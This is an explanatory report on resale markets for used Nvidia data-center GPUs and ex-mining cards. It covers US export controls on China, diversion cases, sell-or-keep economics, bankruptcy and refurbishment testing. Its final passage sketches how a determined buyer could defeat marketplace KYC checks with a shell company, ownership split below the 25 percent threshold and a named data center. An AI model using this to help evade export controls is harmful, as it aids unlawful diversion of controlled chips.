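# Secondary markets for used data-center GPUs and former cryptocurrency-mining hardware

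## The hardware, the people who trade it and the export controls

The secondary market for computing hardware includes every sale after the first sale to an end user. Processors used for artificial intelligence (AI) reach this market from two main sources. One is companies with data centers, which replace their AI processors with faster ones or go out of business while the old ones still work. The other is cryptocurrency miners, who had bought millions of graphics cards and lost the main income from most of them in September 2022, when the Ethereum network changed how it kept its ledger.

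Three weeks later the US government began to require a license for sales of the most capable AI processors to China, and until 2026 its standing policy was to refuse licenses for the best of them. Sales of new chips are fairly easy to regulate because the maker is a single company with lawyers and a customer list. Used chips are harder to regulate because they may belong to the creditors of a failed startup, or to a dealer who bought them from another dealer. Can buyers who are barred from buying these chips new get them used?

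### Accelerators and gaming cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of small arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw images for games. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which can also be split into many small calculations done at once, so GPUs became the usual machines for training AI models and running them afterwards (inference). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the American company Nvidia's share at over 90 percent of data-center GPU sales and over 80 percent of desktop GPU sales. The trade in used AI hardware is therefore mostly in Nvidia products.

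A gaming card is a board for a home computer, while a data-center GPU, or accelerator, is a processor for servers. They differ in several ways, most importantly in memory. A GPU has to fetch the numbers it multiplies from memory, and with large models this often limits its speed. Since 2016 Nvidia's main accelerators have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor with a very wide connection to it. Gaming cards and some lower-priced accelerators use GDDR memory, which is slower but costs less. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, had 24 gigabytes of GDDR, while the A100 accelerator of the same year came with 40 gigabytes of HBM, and later with 80.

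A model too big for one GPU has to run on several, which constantly exchange results. Accelerators do this over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which carries up to 600 gigabytes a second on the A100. PCI Express, the ordinary expansion slot in computers of that time, carried about a tenth as much.

Accelerators also differ in physical form, which limits where a second-hand buyer can use them. Some are plug-in cards that fit an ordinary server slot. The faster versions, called SXM modules, bolt onto a special board, usually eight to a server, and are of little use without the right one. Unlike gaming cards, neither kind normally has its own fans, so the server must blow air over them or, in newer systems, pump liquid past them. Cooling matters because they draw so much power. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 of 2025 at 1,100 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

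Nearly all the accelerators discussed here belong to four Nvidia generations. The last column lists versions that Nvidia weakened to stay within US rules on sales to China.

| Generation | First release | Main accelerators | Versions for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 2017 | V100 | none |
| Ampere | 2020 | A100 | A800 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100, H200 | H800, H20 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | B100, B200; B300 from 2025 | B30 (planned in 2025) |

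The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it reached customers about two years after the Hopper design appeared.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years across the 102 data-center GPUs in their dataset. Memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. On those trends, a four-year-old accelerator has about a seventh of the speed of a new one and over 40 percent of its memory. The speeds are Nvidia's theoretical maximums, so the gap in real work will differ. The slower growth in memory helps explain why a second-hand market exists, because owners who need more speed sell GPUs that are slow but can still hold a useful model.

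### Why miners owned graphics cards

A proof-of-work cryptocurrency records transactions in a shared ledger kept by its participants instead of a bank. Participants called miners compete to add each new block of transactions. A miner's machine attaches an arbitrary number to the block and runs both through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output falls below a target that the network sets, the miner publishes the block and collects new coins. Otherwise the machine tries another number, making many millions of attempts a second. Income depends on attempts per second, so miners buy the hardware with the lowest cost per attempt.

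Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function, a short, fixed calculation that engineers can lay out directly in silicon. An AI company might want a Bitcoin miner's building and power connection, but it can't run models on the machines. Ethereum's designers chose a function that made each guess read from random places in a data file of several gigabytes. Speed then depended on memory, which graphics cards have in abundance, so purpose-built machines had much less of an advantage. Most Ethereum miners bought gaming cards, which are still general-purpose GPUs after two years of mining. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake, under which people who pledge coins as security take turns adding blocks. The switch ended Ethereum mining and the income miners earned from it.

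### Who sells and who buys

Much of the public information about the trade comes from people in it. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes the participants in some detail. Philpot is marketing director at Luxor Technology, which serves cryptocurrency miners. The account of who does what is useful, but the optimism about how well old GPUs hold their value calls for more caution.

The largest first owners are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies that run their own fleets of data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Next are the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius whose main business is renting out GPUs. Startups and universities own smaller clusters. Ethereum miners had gaming cards to sell in 2022. Some Bitcoin miners later bought GPUs to rent out for AI or image rendering rather than to mine Bitcoin, and Philpot counts these miners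 among today's likely sellers.

Lenders matter because neoclouds borrow against their GPUs. If a borrower defaults, the lender may end up with racks of GPUs it doesn't want to run.

Several kinds of middlemen operate between the first owner and the second. IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms remove retired equipment, wipe its storage, test it, and resell or recycle it. Philpot names Procurri and Bitpro as two that handle GPUs from hyperscalers and large enterprises. Refurbishers repair and test hardware and may add a warranty, for which buyers pay extra. Brokers find buyers for sellers, often without holding the goods. Online marketplaces handle the rest, sometimes as parts. Philpot found a used board carrying eight A100s on eBay. One company may do several of these jobs. The same dealers may also resell new chips, so a resold chip is not necessarily used. This distinction matters when estimating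 how much smuggled hardware is second-hand.

According to Philpot, neoclouds are the main buyers because used servers let them charge less than hyperscalers. Other buyers include small companies and research institutions with tight budgets, and "companies in regions with limited access to new GPU supply". That last description could refer to companies waiting for Nvidia to fill their orders or to those that US law forbids Nvidia to supply.

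### The controls on sales to China

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that specify which goods need an export license, and for which destinations, users and uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The EAR cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so they apply to Nvidia's accelerators even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them.

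The export controls mainly target China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. The same restrictions cover Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A Chinese company can't avoid the license requirement by moving an office abroad, because the requirement also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says the controls are meant to preserve the US lead in chips and AI, slow China's progress, and counter "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial advances to military use. If a civilian laboratory's results may go to the army, a blacklist of arms makers is too narrow. Before 2022, US officials relied mainly on lists of named companies, and firms restructured to avoid them. Critics say the controls push China to build its own chips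 and cause American companies to lose influence there. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the chip rules, so it is hard to say how much the controls added to that effort.

The sequence began on 7 October 2022, when BIS placed export controls on chips above certain performance thresholds, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100.

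In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first rule to cover those versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less computing power but fast memory, which suits inference.

U.S. export policy changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers for chip sales. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government told Nvidia that spring that the H20 needed a license, then in August approved its sale in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Chinese authorities soon raised security concerns about the chip.

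In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The government collects its share as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The matching export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a change of this kind could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

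The January rule eases review only for exports from the United States. An application to send an H200 to China from a third country (a reexport), or to transfer one between users inside China (an in-country transfer), still faces a presumption of denial. This matters for the second-hand trade because a chip already abroad faces a stricter policy than an identical one that Nvidia ships from the United States.

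By then Beijing was also restricting which chips could enter the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Even at $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the Hong Kong stock must have come from sales in other quarters,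 or one of the figures is misleading. US export law counts chips in Hong Kong as already in China, although Beijing's import controls still keep them out of the mainland market.

The newest US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dates from 19 November 2026. It requires licenses for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will be sent on to other countries. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the seller files reports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement covers transfers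 within those five countries as well as shipments to them, so it also applies to local resale.

### Lawful used sales, diversion and recirculation

Stories about old GPUs turning up in new hands tend to run together three different flows of hardware.

Most lawful sales of used hardware are routine. For example, an American cloud company retires a few hundred A100s, an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm tests them, and a German university buys them. Sending the hardware across a border doesn't evade export controls if no license is required or the seller has one.

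Diversion means moving controlled hardware, new or used, to a destination or user without the license that the EAR require. A prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a suspicion that Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. US officials asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, which suggests that the chips were new. If so, the case provides little information about the second-hand market, even if prosecutors prove every part of it. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, which may break the November rule but does not involve moving hardware.

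Recirculation is the resale of hardware already inside a restricted country, so it does not add to the country's stock. For example, a Beijing startup that bought A100s in 2021, when no license was necessary, might sell them to a company in Hangzhou in 2026. Such a sale can still matter because it may put the chips to better use or transfer them to a military institute, and US law may treat it as an unlicensed in-country transfer.

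Advertisements seldom show a chip's history. An A800 or H20 on sale in Shenzhen probably entered China lawfully. An A100 could have arrived before the export controls or in violation of them. An H100 very likely came in by diversion, but it may have been new when it entered, and every sale since then has been recirculation. If three successive owners advertise that card, a researcher who counts advertisements will count it as three H100s.

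## Why owners sell, keep or destroy data-center GPUs

Owners sell data-center GPUs when they decide the chips are worth more sold than kept. In 2026, owners of the same model reached opposite conclusions. In August, the neocloud CoreWeave told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a customer had agreed to rent A100s into 2029. In October, a dealer offered 9,600 retired A100s on eBay. Both owners may have been right, because the better choice depends on how busy the chips are and what else could use their electricity.

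### The sell-or-keep calculation

An owner who keeps a GPU collects rent, pays running costs and can still sell the GPU later. Future money is worth less than money today, so the owner discounts it. Selling makes sense when

P₀ > (R₁ − C₁)/(1 + d) + (R₂ − C₂)/(1 + d)² + … + (Rₙ − Cₙ)/(1 + d)ⁿ + Pₙ/(1 + d)ⁿ

P₀ is today's resale price minus the cost of removing, testing and shipping the GPU. R is a year's rent, C is a year's running costs, d is the annual discount rate, and Pₙ is the resale price after n more years. A company that uses its own GPUs can use what it would otherwise pay a cloud provider as R. The original purchase price doesn't appear because a company that paid $15,000 for an A100 and could now get $4,000 has lost the other $11,000 whether it sells or not.

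Here is an example for one 40-gigabyte A100 over two more years.

| Input | Value per GPU |
|---|---|
| Resale price today | $6,200 |
| Rent | $1.29 an hour |
| Share of hours rented | 70 percent |
| Electricity | 1 kilowatt at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $876 a year |
| Space, staff and repairs | $2,000 a year |
| Resale price after two years | $3,000 |
| Discount rate | 15 percent a year |

The resale price is roughly what the eBay dealer asked per GPU. The rent is the on-demand rate that the neocloud Lambda listed for this version in 2025, and the electricity price is a little above the average American industrial customers paid that year. Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so 1 kilowatt per GPU allows for the rest of the server and some cooling. The other inputs are assumptions.

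The GPU brings in $7,910 a year, or $5,034 after costs. Two years of that income is worth $8,184 today, and the later sale adds $2,268, so keeping the GPU is worth about $10,450. The owner should keep it, even if a buyer would pay the dealer's full asking price.

Selling becomes the better choice if the rent falls below about 86 cents an hour, or if customers rent the GPU less than 47 percent of the time. Low use probably accounts for many sales. A cloud company with a waiting list will stay well above 47 percent, but a startup that bought a cluster to train one model and has no sales staff to find tenants could easily fall below it.

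### When the data center is full

The example so far assigns no cost to the GPU's place in the data center. But when the data center is full, an old GPU uses electricity that could power a newer one. If a kilowatt supplied to the newest hardware would earn K dollars a year in profit, after paying for that hardware, then keeping an old GPU that draws w kilowatts costs its owner an extra K × w dollars a year, which should be included in C. In the example, keeping the A100 stops being worthwhile once K exceeds about $2,600.

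New hardware is so expensive that it needs a lot of revenue to earn that much. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Nvidia put its own sales at $40 billion per gigawatt, or $40,000 per kilowatt, for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If an operator spreads that cost over five years, with the running costs and discount rate from the example, each kilowatt of new hardware must bring in about $17,400 a year before it is worth replacing the A100.

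CoreWeave's forecast suggests that new GPUs may not earn $17,400 per kilowatt. The company expects to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $18.5 to $19.5 billion and more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power, or roughly $10,000 per kilowatt, which is not far above the $7,900 from the old A100. The comparison is crude, since the average covers old chips as well as new ones and companies measure power in different ways. Nvidia advertises much higher earnings for its newest systems. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Nvidia promised up to ten times Blackwell's revenue from Vera Rubin. If customers got even a modest part of that increase, operators would start removing A100s from every full building.

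Owners who want to replace old GPUs would also need to obtain new ones, and Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028. Many older buildings can't power or cool the new chips. A current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a rack of 32 A100s draws perhaps 30 kilowatts. In a building designed for the older racks, owners may have no newer GPUs they can install instead. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* likewise credits power constraints and legacy infrastructure with keeping old GPUs profitable.

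### The supercomputer on eBay

The October offer came from Core 4 Solutions, an American dealer in servers and GPU clusters. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that Core 4 wanted $59.7 million, including ground shipping, for 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors.

ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), a Russian report, lists the servers in each rack. Four compute servers each had eight 40-gigabyte A100s in SXM form, two 64-core processors and a terabyte of memory. Three management servers each had two processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. Multiplying these quantities by 300 gives exactly the advertised totals.

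The price is about $6,200 per GPU, including everything else. ServerNews roughly valued the GPUs at $24 million (about $2,500 each), the processors at $3 million and the memory at $1.1 million. That leaves $31.6 million for the racks, power supplies, cooling, network cards and the dealer's margin. ServerNews considered the price justified, but the $31.6 million is more than half of the total, which seems high.

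Another reason for doubt is that Core 4 lists a much smaller cluster at a lower price per gigabyte of GPU memory, $135 compared with $155 for the big one. Core 4 Solutions' undated page *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* offers 240 refurbished 80-gigabyte A100s for $2.6 million, or about $10,800 each. The GPUs come in liquid-cooled servers with newer processors, and the price includes network switches and a one-year warranty. A buyer taking forty times as many GPUs would normally expect to pay less per gigabyte.

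Little is known about where the 300 racks came from. Tom's Hardware calls them decommissioned, and neither ServerNews nor the Hungarian site PCWPlus names a former owner. Three hundred identical racks suggest one large operator. It is also unclear whether Core 4 had bought the racks or was selling them on the owner's behalf.

It is also not known whether anyone bought the system. CNews' *На маркетплейсе выставлен на продажу за $60 млн суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026), another Russian report, said that 11 people were watching the offer and one of them had put it in a shopping cart. According to PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet*, the listing ended on 28 October, either because someone bought the system or because the offer expired.

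At 1 kilowatt per GPU, a buyer would need nearly 10 megawatts of spare power to run the whole system. Few companies have that much, and those that do can ask Nvidia for newer chips. The system seems more likely to sell in pieces, at unpublished prices, than whole for $59.7 million. The listing is decent evidence that somebody retired a very large A100 cluster, but it doesn't reliably show what such a cluster is worth.

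### Why CoreWeave keeps its A100s

CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, announced the contract into 2029 on the August earnings call and called its price attractive but gave no figure. In 2029 the A100's design will be nine years old. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to profit "nine years after deployment", which doesn't follow from the design's age, because Nvidia sold A100s for several years and CoreWeave may have installed these well after 2020.

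The way CoreWeave borrows makes keeping old GPUs attractive. Its typical customer contract lasts five years, and the income over that term repays the loan that paid for the hardware. CoreWeave then owns the cluster free of debt and can rent it out again, or run models on it and charge customers for the output. Most of what it then earns above running costs is extra profit. Selling the GPUs before the loan is repaid is harder, because the lender has a claim on them and would normally have to agree.

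Before the A100 deal, CoreWeave had signed a new contract for a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price as soon as the old one expired, according to its chief executive, Michael Intrator. Deals like these show that some customers will pay well for old chips. But Agrawal told an analyst that renewals concern "a very limited part of our fleet", so the deals can't show what would happen if most of the fleet came off contract at once.

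Nvidia reports the same trend across the market. In May 2026 it told investors that rental prices had risen 20 percent since January for the H100 and nearly 15 percent for the A100. In August it said that customers were fully using its hardware in every cloud it supplied. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese account of the November call, says that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, even though the newer Vera Rubin was already shipping in volume.

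Both companies gain if investors believe that old GPUs hold their value, because CoreWeave borrows against its GPUs and Nvidia sells more of them when lenders are comfortable lending against them. "Up to twice" describes the best renewal rather than the typical one. Still, shareholders can sue over false statements on an earnings call, and CoreWeave raised prices about 25 percent across its products in July, which a company with many idle GPUs would be unlikely to do.

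Higher rents directly raise the value of keeping a GPU. If the A100 in the example rented for 15 percent more, keeping it would be worth about $12,400, twice the asking price on eBay.

### What the largest owners do with retired chips

The biggest owners have many uses for a chip besides renting it out or selling it. A hyperscaler can move an accelerator from training new models to running finished ones, then to cheaper cloud rentals or internal work. Microsoft rented out V100 machines in one Azure product line until September 2025, about eight years after the chip's release.

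Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe similar processes for retired equipment. They reuse working parts as spares or in refurbished servers, sell some of the surplus and send the rest for recycling. Microsoft sorts its retired servers at sites it calls Circular Centers, and reported reusing or recycling about 91 percent of its servers and components in 2024. That figure doesn't show how many GPUs other companies could buy, because it combines reuse with recycling and counts memory and disks as well as GPUs.

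Shredding makes more sense for disks than for GPUs. A disk keeps customers' data when the power is off, so a company that can't be sure of wiping it will destroy it. A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and its only permanent storage is a small amount for the software that starts the device. Shredding a working A100 therefore throws away thousands of dollars to avoid a fairly small risk of leaking data.

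Owners may have reasons not to sell. Removal, testing, freight and legal checks can cost more than an old chip will fetch, and a large company may not want the trouble if its hardware later turns up with a forbidden buyer. An owner can also lose a GPU's resale value by waiting. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026), Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that recovers and recycles equipment, argues that operators should plan a GPU's next use before installing it, or they may end up with valuable hardware sitting idle. Re-Teck sells that kind of planning, but the advice makes financial sense because an unplugged GPU earns no rent while its resale price falls.

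Google's own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), have hardly reached the second-hand market. Google designed them for its own data centers and for years only rented them to customers, so no outside company owned a data-center TPU that it could resell. A used TPU would also be hard to use outside Google's data centers because it is made to fit Google's boards and racks, connects to other TPUs through Google's own network, and depends on software that Google maintains. A used Nvidia A100, by contrast, has many potential buyers who already own suitable servers and know Nvidia's software. Google has recently begun supplying TPUs to data centers run by others, so a small resale trade could appear when those TPUs age.

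### When the owner goes bankrupt

Who owns a failed company's GPUs depends on how the company paid for them. The company owns any it bought outright, and their value goes to its creditors. Leased GPUs still belong to the leasing firm. If the company borrowed to buy them, it usually owns them through a subsidiary, and the lender holds a lien, which gives it the right to take the hardware if the borrower defaults. Large neoclouds rely heavily on this kind of borrowing.

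Under US law, a lender can repossess the GPUs after a default, provided it does so peacefully, and sell them on commercially reasonable terms. In practice it needs help from the data-center operator, which may also be owed rent. If the borrower files for bankruptcy first, an automatic stay stops the repossession. The company or a trustee can then ask the court to approve a sale. The buyer normally gets the GPUs free of earlier claims, and the lender's lien moves to the sale proceeds. The lender may also bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, and so acquire the GPUs itself. If the GPUs were leased, the leasing firm can recover them once the bankrupt company gives up the lease or the court lifts the stay.

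It is hard to find a public account from 2023 to 2026 that gives both the quantity and the price of accelerators sold in bankruptcy or repossessed by a lender. The clearest precedent comes from Bitcoin mining. In 2022 Stronghold Digital Mining agreed to hand about 26,000 mining machines to its lender, NYDIG, which canceled about $67 million of debt in return. The deal shows how a lender can take over computing hardware without a court fight, but it isn't evidence of GPU prices because the machines were built only to mine Bitcoin.

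Private settlements could hide some cases. Cases are also likely rare because a lender does better by keeping a GPU cluster running. Selling a bare A100 for $2,500 would recover about half of what the example GPU earns in a year after costs. With rents rising, the lender would rather find a new operator or sell the whole business with its power supply and customers, so the hardware would change owners but stay in its racks.

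Nvidia also has a stake in avoiding fire sales. It now guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income by promising to pay for part of a data center's capacity, and takes a share of the revenue above that minimum. Nvidia says the guarantee gives lenders the confidence to finance the project, but it also exposes Nvidia to losses if rents collapse. The company argues that its risk is limited because other customers could use the same hardware. That is probably true if one neocloud fails, but a drop in demand for AI that made many fail together would also remove those other customers.

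### Are upgrades flooding the market?

Some traders say that large numbers of used data-center GPUs are already reaching the market. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), published in April, claims that the largest technology companies are retiring clusters "barely two years old" and that H100s installed in 2024 have begun to reach brokers. It puts the price of used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023, and estimates that upgrades displaced $4.2 billion worth of GPUs in 2025 and 2026.

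That estimate of $4.2 billion is about a twentieth of the $89 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for a single quarter of 2026. The gap in units is smaller because old chips sell for less. At the trader's prices, $4.2 billion would buy between 930,000 and 1.5 million A100s. If dealers were really selling that many, Core 4's cluster would be about one percent of the trade or less, yet it was unusual enough to make the news in Russia and Hungary.

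GPU rents rose, which suggests that owners were not retiring hardware in bulk. They do that only when customers stop wanting the chips or something better replaces them, and either should push rents down. Most neocloud hardware is also too young to retire. Nvidia expects neoclouds to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 3 a year earlier, so more than half of it will have been running for less than a year.

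Low resale prices alone don't show a glut, though they seem at first to support the traders. A used A100 sells for $2,500 to $4,500 even though it can earn about $5,000 a year after costs. This is partly because a bare module earns nothing until its buyer also has a server, a network, a building with spare power and customers. When power is scarce, whoever controls it collects most of the profit, and uninstalled chips stay cheap however much installed ones earn. Agrawal made a similar point on the CoreWeave call, describing old clusters that are already installed and powered as scarce and valuable. Resale prices can therefore stay low while A100 rents rise.

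James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Core 4 was asking about $50,000 for each group of eight A100s. The Chinese price reflects the smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, so it is weak evidence about supply elsewhere, but it does show that any Western surplus wasn't reaching Chinese buyers freely.

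A growing variety of used accelerators is on sale. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Its founders presumably expect more supply, but used GPUs are not flooding the market in 2026. Whether they will should be clearer around 2028, when five-year contracts on the first large H100 clusters run out and Nvidia's shortage of new chips might ease. Owners could then have many old GPUs to sell and, for the first time in years, plenty of new ones available to replace them.

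## How used accelerators are tested, priced and sold

A buyer can't tell by looking whether a used accelerator works, or even whether it is the model on the label. Most of the work of reselling one is checking both. Suppose a neocloud retires eight servers holding 64 A100s and calls an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm.

### From the rack to the next owner

The neocloud first sends the buyer a list of its equipment. exIT Technologies, an American IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, says in *Sell Your Used NVIDIA GPUs For Top Dollar* that it replies with a quote within two business days and holds it for a week. The quote is based on the seller's description, so the firm will normally want to lower it if the equipment tests poorly.

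Removing accelerators from a server can ruin them. SXM modules sit on dense connectors under heavy heat sinks, and a technician who lifts one at an angle can bend the pins. Static electricity can also destroy a chip without visible damage. Selling whole servers avoids most of these risks and keeps the modules with the right baseboard, which matters because a baseboard made for V100s won't take A100s. The cooling must match too. A module with a liquid-cooled plate can't run in an air-cooled server until someone replaces the plate.

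Modules sold without a baseboard cost less. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who saw 40-gigabyte A100 modules for as little as $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them". A seller had asked $4,500 for the plug-in version in April 2025, although some of the difference may be due to the sixteen months between the two posts.

The ITAD firm wipes or shreds the servers' disks. The management controller is easier to forget. This small computer on the main board lets administrators operate the server remotely, and it can still hold passwords and network addresses after the disks are wiped or shredded.

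Next, technicians inventory the GPUs by serial number, comparing the number on each label with the one stored in the GPU, which Nvidia's software can read, and with the seller's list. A mismatch could mean a typing error, a swapped part or theft. Fraudsters have long sold cheap gaming cards with firmware altered to report the name of a better model. Someone could try to pass off a 40-gigabyte A100 as an 80-gigabyte one in the same way, though confirmed cases involving accelerators are hard to find. Trying to fill all 80 gigabytes of memory would expose the fake.

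The GPUs then run at full load for several hours while technicians watch for any that overheat, slow down or stop responding. *Certified Refurbished*, by the small Indian reseller RawCompute, also lists repeated heating and cooling, which can reveal weak solder joints. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer's tests for a 128-GPU cluster built entirely from second-hand parts. The team stress-tested the V100s before installing them, rejected those that weren't good enough, and still kept 10 percent more GPUs than it needed.

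Memory needs its own check. Accelerators use error-correcting code, which repairs single-bit errors and can detect two-bit errors but not repair them. An A100 can also permanently replace failing rows of memory with spare ones, and it stores a count of the replacements. A few replacements are harmless, but a GPU that has run out of spares is probably only good for parts. The count is a poor measure of total use, and the standard tools don't show a GPU's total running hours or its past temperatures. Buyers who want that history need the seller's monitoring logs, which the seller can lose or edit.

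Hidden wear may matter less than buyers fear. Philpot cites a failure rate of about 9 percent a year for H100s, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Zeoli points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) that Meta counted interruptions, many of which end with a restart. Staff at an American supercomputing center replaced only six GPUs among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That is 0.36 percent a year for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s. Six replacements is a small sample, and none of those GPUs had been removed and transported by truck, but the true failure rate is probably much nearer 1 percent than 9.

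Technicians also record each GPU's firmware version, because unusual firmware may mean that an earlier owner altered the card. Even a GPU in perfect condition can lose Nvidia's software support. In August 2025, version 13 of CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia GPUs, dropped support for the V100 and the rest of the Volta generation. V100s still work with older versions of CUDA, but more and more new AI software won't run on them.

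Dealers then grade the hardware by their own standards. At RawCompute, A means like new and B means minor cosmetic wear. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the GPU trading platform Stoa, uses A for new, B for refurbished and C for used. A "grade A" card could therefore be used on one site and new on another.

"Refurbished" normally means a dealer has tested the hardware and guarantees it. Philpot says refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than those sold as is. Much of that premium pays for a warranty, which IntuitionLabs found can be narrow. The reseller ServerMonkey covers most servers for a year and Alta Technologies offers some customers three years, but both warranties end if the buyer resells the hardware. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for data-center GPUs, so a buyer has to ask about each one.

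A buyer who pays in advance may receive nothing, while a seller risks never being paid if the hardware ships first. On Stoa, the payment is held until the buyer has received and inspected the hardware. An eight-GPU A100 server can weigh more than 120 kilograms, and rough transport can loosen its heat sinks, so a sensible buyer repeats the stress test before the return period ends.

### Sales channels and their checks on buyers

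An IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm suits an owner who wants the racks removed and will accept a dealer's price. A broker may find a higher price, but has less reason to tell the buyer and seller much about each other. On eBay, a seller can reach buyers from hobbyists to companies with $60 million to spend on a retired A100 cluster, but has to do most of the work of selling.

Several firms opened more organized marketplaces in 2026. Compute Exchange started one in July that works like a broker. Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with shipping and closing the deal. SiliconANGLE reports that requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, though some may not have led to sales. Compute Exchange's chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price benchmarks, so the marketplace has close ties to one of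 the companies that tell buyers what a fair price is.

Stoa, which is open only to institutions, works more like an exchange. A buyer describes the hardware, dealers quote firm prices, and the trade is binding once the buyer accepts one.

What these companies say about checking buyers varies a good deal:

- Compute Exchange described its suppliers as "qualified" when it launched, but announced no checks on buyers.
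- Stoa promises "verified counterparties". Its founders say they meet every participant, and that the marketplace so far handles only trades within the United States. A separate brokerage desk arranges international deals.
- Nodestream (2026), a marketplace from a company with roots in Bitcoin mining, announced that it checks business identity, money-laundering risk, export controls and proof of funds. It also says it traces hardware down to serial numbers. It accepts payment in cryptocurrency.
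- The seller behind Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* asks for the buyer's registration, everyone who owns at least 25 percent, the data center and the intended use. The form takes about 15 minutes.
- The Singapore reseller behind Maxicom's *AI Hardware Desk* says it asks for end-user statements where the rules require them and declines sales when it can't see a clear route to an export license.
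- eBay's rules leave it to buyers and sellers to obey export law.

The companies describe these checks themselves, and no outsider has published a test of them. The checks would probably stop a careless buyer, but a determined one could set up a shell company, split its ownership among five people with 20 percent each, and name a real data center in a permitted country.

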